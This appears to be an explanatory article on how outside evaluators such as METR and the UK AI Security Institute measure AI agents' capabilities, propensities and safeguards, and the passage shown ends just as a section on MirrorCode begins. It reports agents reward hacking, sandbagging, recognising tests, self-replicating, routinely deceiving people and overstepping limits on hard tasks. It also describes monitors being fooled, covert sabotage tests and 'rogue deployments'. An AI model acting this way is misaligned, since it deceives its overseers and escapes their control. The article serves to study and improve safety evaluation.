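# Measuring the safety of AI agents: how outside evaluators test autonomous capability, and what the tests miss

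## Agents, evaluations and the organisations that test from outside

An AI agent is a language model joined to tools and a control loop that let it act over many steps. A language model alone takes in text and produces text. If it can also run commands, open files or browse the web, it can write software, look for weak points in a network or carry out experiments, often with nobody approving the individual steps. AI companies already use agents for a significant amount of their own engineering, according to the *Progress Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced agents.

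Evaluating an agent's safety means collecting evidence about whether it could cause serious harm in use, mostly by giving it tasks and studying what it does. Developers test their own models, and some models are also tested or assessed for risks by outside evaluators, which are organisations other than the developer. Few outside evaluators exist, and most are only a few years old.

### One agent and one broken program

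An evaluator might test whether an agent can repair a small program that calculates when invoices fall due. One of the program's twenty automatic checks fails because the program gets the date wrong in leap years. The task consists of the instruction ("fix the failing check"), the folder of files and the rule for judging the outcome.

The model is the trained network that takes the instruction as input and generates a reply. It cannot open a file itself and can only output a request to open one, in a fixed format. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, which are actions such as reading a file, editing a line or running the checks. It also returns the results to the model and keeps the loop going. When the model requests a file, the scaffold opens it and adds the contents to the model's input. In this example, the model requests the date code, requests a run of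 the checks, receives the error message, proposes a change and requests another run. When all twenty checks pass, the model outputs a message that it has finished, and the scaffold ends the loop.

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The transcript records the agent's messages, tool calls and outputs during that run, and its reasoning where the evaluator can see it. The score is the number the judging rule assigns, in this case 1 if every check passes and 0 if any fails. A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so a single run is weak evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, normally repeated each task ten times with each model for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of its testing. If the invoice agent succeeds in seven runs out of ten, its success rate is 70%.

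That 70% reflects the whole agent, not just the model. On SWE-bench, a public set of software repair problems, the UK AI Security Institute compared models in a bare scaffold with models in the best scaffolds built by outside developers. In late 2024 the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%, although the gap later shrank. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance on a test, through better tools, clearer instructions or more attempts. An evaluator who does it badly will report that an agent cannot do something that a more patient user could get it to do. The institute says its own results may generally underestimate the best performance agents can reach.

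Scores can also be too high. If the agent in one of the seven successful runs had deleted the failing check without touching the date code, the run would still have scored 1. This is cheating, also called reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting flaws in the test or using forbidden methods. An evaluator who looks only at scores will miss it. Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, makes scores too low. Test awareness is a model's recognition that it is being evaluated. It matters because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in ordinary use.

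A success rate means little without some idea of how hard the task was. Evaluators use a human baseline, which is the measured time or success of skilled people on the same task. If experienced programmers need fifteen minutes for the invoice program, it is a fifteen-minute task, however long the agent takes. METR uses many such tasks to estimate an agent's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the agent is predicted to complete at a given rate, usually 50%. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview with one of the method's developers, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025 with a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model should succeed roughly half the time on tasks that take skilled people about that long. The figure does not mean that the model works for that long or that it can replace an employee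 for that long.

Rein's examples range from seconds to hours of human work. Picking out which of several files probably holds a password takes a person seconds. Writing a short script to process a data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Working out how someone has scrambled part of a neural network, and unscrambling it, takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours.

METR wanted a scale of this kind partly because ordinary benchmarks, which count successes on a fixed set of tasks, become less useful as models improve. Models start by failing nearly every task and end close to 100%, or as close as mistakes in the benchmark allow. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish strong models from one another. The time horizon delays saturation but does not prevent it. The longest tasks that Rein described in September 2025 took people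 up to about ten hours, and by the first half of 2026 METR found agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check.

### Can it, would it, and would anything stop it?

Repairing an invoice program harms nobody, but suppose someone has carelessly left a password for the company's live payment server in the same folder. Evaluators now have three things to find out about the agent, and these require different kinds of evidence.

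Capability is what an agent can do when it tries, such as logging in to the server, finding its way around and altering the payment records. An evaluator can test this by building a copy of the server and telling the agent to attack it. Propensity is what an agent tends to do without being told to. An agent whose instructions mention only the failing check might still use the password, perhaps because a file on the live server would help it finish. To test for this, the evaluator has to leave the opportunity open and watch, because ordering an attack would not show what the agent does unprompted. The last question is whether the safeguards would stop the agent. The server might reject logins from that machine, a person might have to approve the connection, or a monitor (a program, often another language model, that checks an agent's activity for misbehaviour) might raise an alarm in time.

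An agent that cannot break into a server is harmless to it, whatever the agent's inclinations. But failing to break in during a test shows that the agent lacks the capability only if it was really trying, and whether it tried is a matter of propensity. A successful break-in settles even less about safety, because it leaves open whether the agent would ever do this unprompted and whether it would get away with it. In cases of misuse, the criminal directing the agent supplies the intention, so the agent's own tendencies matter mainly through its willingness to refuse.

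The UK AI Security Institute's results, which cover models released up to October 2025, show that different tests can give very different pictures of safety, so relying on the self-replication scores alone would be misleading. On its tests of self-replication, meaning an agent's ability to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Models could also sometimes sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when instructed to. However, the institute had no evidence of models attempting either spontaneously. It separately found weaknesses in the misuse safeguards of every system it tested, but the effort experts needed to break them varied widely. For some kinds of malicious request, it differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart.

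METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined all three questions for the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's summary, the agents were strong at long software projects but significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

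To test the safeguards, a METR researcher spent some weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private. Monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost at once, and the models of the time needed similar written reasoning for hard tasks. METR therefore judged that those models would find it very hard to fool the monitors.

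METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a group of agents that operates without people knowing about it or having approved it. From all of this evidence, METR judged that the agents it studied were plausibly capable of starting a very small one and might have had a reason to do so. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Capability scores could not have supported this conclusion, because half of it concerns what the companies could detect and stop.

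The rogue deployment is also an example of a threat model, a description of how an agent's abilities and behaviour could lead to serious harm. Without one, an evaluator cannot know which capabilities to test or what level of each would be dangerous.

### Who tests from outside

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, compares the oversight of AI with that of cars. A US federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards, while AI developers have largely policed themselves and share their models with government testers by voluntary agreement.

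A developer knows its model better than anyone else does, but it also profits from releasing it, which is the most obvious reason to want an outside evaluation. METR also argues that people in charge might not see a danger coming, or might see it and fail to act together, and that events could then move too fast for a late response. So the public needs early warnings and some way to verify what developers are doing about the risks. An outsider can also look across companies, as METR did with four of them, which no single developer can do. But outsiders depend on the companies for access, and the terms vary considerably.

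METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation the following year. It became known for measuring capability and has since moved into propensity and safeguards. It is funded by donations from foundations, individuals and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does use a significant amount of free model access from the companies, which matters because large evaluations are expensive to run.

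The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of Britain's science department and has tested models since November 2023. It began as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in 2025. In *Our 2025 year in review* (2025), Adam Beaumont, then its director, connected the new name with a narrower remit and said the institute had tested more than 30 models. Governments, companies and academics use its free testing software, Inspect. Taxpayers fund AISI, and in October 2026 HM Treasury promised it an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Its present directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI is also one of METR's funders, so the two are not fully independent of each other.

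The American counterpart is in a weaker state. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and, in late 2024, ran joint tests with the British institute on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model that had not yet been released. It was then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as CDO Magazine reported in June 2026. It has since been renamed again and remains within the Commerce Department. A page from NIST, its parent institute, titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs it towards demonstrable risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The examples do not include loss of control over agents, which is METR's central worry. The page also gives the center an unusual task for a testing body, which is to guard against "burdensome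 and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It hired and lost two directors in 2026 and has had only an acting one since. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. Critics fear that politics could now influence the center's findings, while others think being closer to the president might bring it more money. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished in September.

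As of December, NIST lists new CAISSI guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation, and a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using AI. The Associated Press's November statement that the center had stopped publishing its research is therefore slightly too strong. But the new documents cover method, and do not replace the missing reports that Congress asked about in August, on how safely particular systems performed.

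Two smaller private organisations, Apollo Research and Epoch AI, are also mentioned often. Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023 with philanthropic grants, specialises in scheming, where a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge. It therefore mostly studies propensity. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had it test models before release. Epoch AI, a research institute founded in 2022, tracks trends in AI and builds benchmarks. Philanthropic grants paid for much of its early work, and OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch and METR built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the original code.

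The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, is probably the most important of the newer public bodies. It pays METR for technical assistance in assessing loss-of-control risks. Governments also compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Beaumont's institute helped start.

None of these organisations has a settled method. AISI introduced some of its techniques for analysing transcripts only in 2025, and CAISSI's draft on uplift is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The systems they test also keep changing. METR used to list the discovery of new security flaws among the things that AI systems would probably do one day, but removed it because they now do it. Safeguards are no further along. At the end of November 2026, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace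 human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. The comparison with crash tests is also imperfect, because an AI system, unlike a car, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

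## Turning a feared harm into a question a test can answer

Unlike crash testers, who know in advance what harm they are looking for, an evaluator of AI agents has to choose one, because no set of tasks can settle whether an agent is "dangerous" in general. The evaluator usually starts with a threat model, working backwards from the harm to the abilities an agent would need to cause it, and then to tasks that an agent with those abilities could complete.

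### From a threat model to a set of tasks

One feared harm is sabotage by an AI system. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, addresses systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity to pursue a goal and hide it. Such a system could make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic thinks the risk is currently most relevant inside AI companies, where an agent could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

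An evaluator can find out how much the company relies on its agents, and what access they have, by looking at how the company uses them, but the agents' ability to act unnoticed has to be tested. One way is to give an agent an ordinary job and a secret second one, and see whether it can finish both without detection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released in September, includes two tests of covert ability. On LinuxArena the model did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, and on SHADE-Arena it did no better.

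A simplified version of the same exercise for four commonly feared harms looks like this:

| Feared harm | What the agent would need | A task that should be easier than the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Choosing worthwhile experiments, running them and judging the results, for weeks | Speed up the training of a small language model on a fixed budget |
| Self-replication | Getting hold of its own trained network, finding computers to run it on, keeping the copy going | Install a supplied model on a second machine |
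| Sabotage | Pursuing a hidden goal during ordinary work without alerting a monitor | Finish a coding job and a secret side task unnoticed |
| Hacking | Finding a flaw, building an attack on it, moving through a network | Break into a copy of a server with one known flaw |

The weakness of this procedure is that the evaluator may overlook a route to the harm. No task will then cover that route, and good results on the other tasks will not reveal the gap. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight claims to argue that sabotage risk is low. One is that the threat modelling is sufficient, which has to be argued for because all the tests are based on that threat modelling.

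### The inability argument

The most reassuring result an evaluator can get is a failure. The reasoning, often called an inability argument, goes like this:

1. An agent able to cause the harm could also complete these tasks.
2. This agent cannot complete them.
3. So this agent cannot cause the harm.

The argument is valid, and with it the evaluator doesn't have to stage the harm. However, it works in only one direction. Someone who cannot lift 20 kilograms cannot lift 100, but someone who can lift 20 might still be unable to lift 100.

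The first premise, that the tasks are easier than the harm, is hard to check when nobody has seen the harm happen. An agent might fail a task because of a confusing instruction that a real attack would never involve, or a human accomplice might supply the ability the agent lacks. Some practical experience does support the premise. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it noted that agents had rarely done as well in real settings as on benchmarks. It therefore treated benchmark results as rough upper bounds on real ability and compared them with the level it expected each threat model to require.

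An agent's failure on a test supports the second premise only if elicitation was good and the agent was not sandbagging, and both conditions are open to dispute. An April 2026 post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, complained that METR did not test models inside Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding products. A later correction to the post acknowledged that METR had tried Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and found no significant difference, which answers the objection only for that model in that product.

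METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to read through GPT-5's reasoning. This review suggested that the model was probably not sandbagging, or strategically underperforming. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR further confidence that the results were not misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR likewise relied on OpenAI's assertion that training had given the model no incentive to hide relevant information. The second premise can therefore depend partly on assurances from the company whose model is being tested.

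Even where all of these assumptions hold, the argument fails once agents pass the hardest tasks available, because its second premise is then false. METR's original time-horizon tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) acknowledged that frontier models could already complete many of them. In March 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval is too wide to be much use as an upper limit on the model's abilities. According to The Decoder, METR placed the estimate at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder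 to measure.

Developers have run into the same problem. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) conceded that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Its recent models had beaten the best human baselines on many of its automated research tests, and by September it no longer ran those tests on Mythos 5.1. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out hacking capabilities at the highest level in its framework. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level below.

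An evaluator who cannot rule out a capability has not shown that the agent has it. The evaluator can then build harder tasks, look for other kinds of evidence, or act as if the agent were capable. Anthropic does the last of these for known biological and chemical weapons. It finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help a person with basic technical training make such a weapon, so it assumes that the model could and applies the corresponding safeguards.

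### METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5

METR's June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, before Anthropic released the model, is a clear case in which an inability argument no longer worked. METR (2026) wanted a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities, so it tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, some of them centred on research and development. Failure on most of the tasks would have provided that bound. Instead, the model generally outperformed an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved.

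The agent occasionally misread nuanced instructions on difficult tasks. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Despite these mistakes, METR could not establish an upper bound on the agent's capabilities, and said that doing so through testing alone would require more hard tasks that were ready to use.

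The verdict therefore had to rest on the trend across earlier models and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic. METR's results were consistent with Mythos 5 being about as large an advance as that trend would suggest. The extra evidence, which METR did not describe, pointed the same way. Fitting the trend does little to exclude an unexpected jump, because if a set of tasks is too easy to set an upper limit on a model's abilities, a considerably stronger model might have produced much the same results. The mistakes on the open-ended task are probably better evidence, though they come from a single task.

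METR concluded that Mythos 5 was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects that last several weeks. This heavily qualified claim could be true of an agent that can automate most of a long project, all of it some of the time, or all of a three-day project. It could also be true of an agent that automates nothing from end to end but makes every researcher much faster. METR added that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

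In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model to be well below the level of the company's human engineers and described METR's testing as consistent with that judgment. This description is accurate, but METR's findings were also consistent with less reassuring conclusions. METR had relied on information from Anthropic, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

Three months later METR reached nearly the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and running only a few tests of its own. The model was impressive at speeding up the training of a small language model, a task with constant, objective feedback, but fell short of experts on the tests that required the most judgement. METR tentatively thinks that much AI research depends on such judgement, because real feedback is often sparse and expensive.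 This is still an inability argument, but it rests on one missing skill rather than general failure. It would fail if researchers found a way to supply the judgement themselves and leave the rest to agents. METR did expect the model to speed researchers up noticeably.

### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Full automation is a natural target for testing because developers have tied their own precautions to it. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety framework calls for stronger protections. What an evaluation has to establish depends on the threshold, and some thresholds are much easier to test than others.

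The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, as indicated by either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and for a Critical model it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

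The post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that "superhuman" has no criterion, which it needs because models already outperform people in narrow ways. It also points out that in the GPT-5.5 system card, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator. The objection about wording seems right, because evaluators can't choose a task easier than the harm without knowing roughly where the harm begins.

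Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026, either of two conditions meets the threshold for automated research. The first is that Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For this, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and twice the fastest extended rate it has seen without them. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

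Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double the rate would then multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, rather than 2 × 9 = 18. Anthropic also warns that making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

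An inability argument suits the substitution condition well. In CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, a model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to diagnose problems that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored lower, which is evidence against its meeting the condition. Stating this threshold makes the argument much easier to criticise, although outsiders can't run the test themselves because they don't have the company's records.

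The acceleration condition concerns a company's overall pace, so no test of a single model can settle whether it has been met. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February case on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR's verdict on Mythos 5 left the same possibility open. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold.

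On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a share-offering document that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as explaining that the decision was based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the words "observe or expect" allow for a forecast. Anthropic therefore met one of the field's most consequential thresholds without any agent passing a decisive test.

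The consequences of crossing the threshold are also limited. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which include ambitious security research and comprehensive logging of its AI development. Its policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to follow them on its own.

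### Upper bounds and averages

The two conditions in Anthropic's threshold require different measurements. To judge whether a model could replace a research team, evaluators need to know the most an agent can do under favourable conditions. Judging whether AI is speeding up research requires measuring its average performance when ordinary users apply it to their ordinary work. OpenAI's High level, which refers to an assistant for every researcher, is closer to the second condition.

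METR's trial of early-2025 AI tools measured average performance. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked through 246 tasks in their own projects, with AI allowed on only some of them. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. This was useful evidence about whether AI sped up that kind of work at the time, but weak evidence that the same models were harmless, because a tool that slows down a typical expert may still do something dangerous for a person who sets it up well and keeps trying.

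An agent that usually fails can still be dangerous if an attacker can run it repeatedly. If an agent breaks into a server in 10% of runs, its average performance is bad, and few companies would pay for it. But an attacker who can make twenty independent attempts without getting caught has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰).

To inform a decision about whether to release a model or strengthen its safeguards, an evaluator should estimate the most the agent can do. That means giving it good tools and many attempts, and preferring to overestimate its ability rather than underestimate it. Average performance is the better guide to whether AI research is already speeding up, and so to how soon the next evaluation is due. Measuring it requires typical users, typical tools and a comparison group working without AI, and an overestimate is as much of an error as an underestimate.

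## Building tasks and timing people on them

Upper bounds and averages both come from running agents on particular tasks, so a badly made task distorts either one. To estimate time horizons, METR also has to find out how long each task takes a skilled person, which is slow and expensive.

### What a task consists of

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon and described the tasks used to measure it. Each task in HCAST, the largest of METR's task suites, comes with instructions, which run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, and starter resources, typically code, data and documentation. Each also has a scoring function, a program that turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. METR puts the task in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and processing power, where the agent works by typing commands.

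The invoice program from earlier would need some changes before it could serve as a task. The agent can edit the folder that holds the twenty checks, so it could delete the failing one. It could also write the expected dates straight into the program. A careful evaluator would score the run with a separate copy of the checks that the agent can't access, and add a few leap-year dates that the agent has never seen. The instructions then have to cover everything the hidden checks test. If one check requires a date format that the instructions don't mention, a good repair will fail.

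Someone also has to complete each task to show that it is possible. People completed each of METR's original 170 tasks at least once, but this did not catch every fault. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 revision of the collection, dropped 15 tasks and redefined another 40, together about a third of the original collection. The usual reasons were a confusing description, a scoring error or a task that was easy to reward-hack.

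A model's success could also reflect memory rather than skill if the task and its solution were in the public text it was trained on. METR therefore publishes only a small part of HCAST. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, when it tests an open-source model through a hosting company, it needs a host that keeps no copy of the data. Keeping most of the tasks private also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes.

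### From three seconds to thirty hours

METR's original 170 tasks came from three suites:

- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between one minute and about 30 hours.
- RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) supplied seven machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each.
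- SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) supplied 66 single steps that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. METR wrote these to get the earliest models onto the scale, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed everything longer than a minute.

Most of the examples below come from Kwa and colleagues. The neural-network task, mentioned earlier, comes from Rein's interview with AXRP, and the robot task comes from the journalist Timothy B. Lee's article *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

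| Human time | Suite | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | SWAA | Pick out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names |
| 1 minute | HCAST | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | HCAST | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | HCAST | Work out from examples how to convert data to another format, and write a script that does it |
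| 8 hours | HCAST | Make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, using a graphics processor |
| 8 hours | RE-Bench | Repair a neural network after someone has scrambled part of it |
| About 30 hours | HCAST | Fix the control program of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip |

The easiest way to make a hard benchmark is to keep only the questions that current models get wrong, but this makes models look worse compared with people than they really are. METR aimed instead for realistic tasks that require economically useful skills, and the SWAA tasks were written before the writers saw any AI results.

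The HCAST tasks form 46 families of similar tasks, such as making a 3×3 crossword and making a 5×5 one. An agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine tasks therefore counts as three tasks (9 × 1/3).

### Timing skilled people

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the longer tasks. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible, and pays bonuses for success and for beating other people's times. It records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and throws out attempts that used forbidden AI tools.

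On RE-Bench, the task length is instead fixed at eight hours, and contractors get the best score they can in that time. The pass mark is the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. The contractors could use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark. For the SWAA tasks, METR's own staff work in a web app that stops the clock as soon as they choose an answer. METR's usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each measurement, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds.

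Times on the same task can vary a lot from person to person. Suppose three contractors finish a task in 30 minutes, 40 minutes and 3 hours. The ordinary average is 83 minutes, about twice as long as two of the three needed, because the slow attempt dominates. METR uses the geometric mean instead, which for three people means multiplying the times together and taking the cube root:

∛(30 × 40 × 180) = ∛216,000 = 60 minutes

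In a geometric mean, a time twice as long as the typical one and a time half as long cancel out. This suits completion times, which Kwa and colleagues found to be roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve). The geometric mean also predicted AI performance better than the ordinary average did.

Now suppose the slowest contractor had given up after two hours. METR leaves out failed attempts, so it would put the task's length at √(30 × 40), or about 35 minutes. That is more than 40% shorter than before, even though the task is no easier.

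One reason for this rule, Rein told AXRP, is that a failure may reveal little about a task's difficulty, because the person may never have used a crucial tool or may have got bored. The pay also gave contractors a reason to abandon a hard task early for one they expected to earn more from. And METR had too few attempts at each task to work out how the chance of success rises with time.

Even so, the rule probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, because often fewer than half of the attempts at a long task succeeded. When they applied the time-horizon method to the contractors, people paid for up to eight hours' work had a time horizon of only about an hour and a half. They consider that figure artificially low because the contractors had an incentive to quit. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated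 that taking failures into account would raise models' time horizons by 28–47%.

On short tasks, much of the measured time can be overhead. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A "ten-minute" task might therefore contain only five minutes of real work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, and this overhead may be part of the reason.

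If nobody finishes a task under the proper conditions, METR estimates its length from how long people took during quality checks, which have looser rules, and from the times for similar tasks. It did this for 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks in the original collection. As far as Rein remembered, one of these tasks involves an altered version of MD5, an old method for reducing a file to a short code. The agent has to find two different inputs that produce the same code.

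### Scoring, messiness and the human yardstick

All the tasks in the three suites have automatic scoring, which makes them easy to repeat. METR runs each task six times, or roughly a thousand runs in total, to measure one model. But every task must have a result that a program can score, which limits how much the tasks can involve open-ended work and value judgements.

METR tried human scoring on a handful of real problems from one of its own code repositories. The repository's maintainers graded each solution as if they were reviewing a colleague's work, and their scores correlated at 88–91%. Outside contractors took more than twice as long to grade a solution, and their scores correlated at only 50–60%, so reliable grading seems to require people who know the project. At three and a half minutes per solution, the maintainers would need nearly 60 hours to grade a thousand runs, and most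 of these problems were small.

Evaluators also choose how messy to make the tasks. Kwa and colleagues checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 features that make real work messy, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each extra feature lowered agents' success rates by roughly 8%, after adjusting for task length.

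Clean tasks are fairer to both agents and people, and failures on them are easier to interpret, but they leave out much of what makes real work hard. Rein mentioned a colleague who would call none of METR's tasks messy, because they all come with instructions, while in real life much of the challenge is deciding what to do.

Who is timed can matter even more. One problem from METR's repository took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Across the problems that both groups attempted, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, often because they didn't know the tools or techniques the project used. METR bases its time horizons on contractors, so it recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelance contractor, not for someone who already knows the project.

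The repository results give this measure some support, because agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict and less often than the maintainers' times would suggest. However, agents and contractors struggled for different reasons. The agents knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code. One problem involved writing simple comments across ten files. It took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93, and the agents never fully solved it in about 30 runs.

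Whose times to use also depends on the threat model. A hacker who has just broken into a network doesn't know it well, so contractors' times are probably a reasonable guide to how hard the work is. Researchers at an AI company know their own code well, so maintainers' times are probably the better comparison for automated research.

### Why long tasks are scarce

Rein roughly estimated that timing people on HCAST cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. Creating the tasks cost even more. In total, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours.

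Timing people on longer tasks is much more expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, according to Lee, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task (four working weeks) would cost at least $8,000. If half of all attempts failed, METR would need about six to get three successes, which would cost $48,000 if the failures also took the full 160 hours. Twenty such tasks would cost nearly $1 million. Recruitment could be an even bigger obstacle, because many experienced programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part.

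METR's evidence is weakest for the longest tasks, which it needs to measure the strongest models. The January 2026 revision enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged collection as nearly saturated. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported in November that METR had since added far longer and more open-ended tasks.

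### MirrorCode

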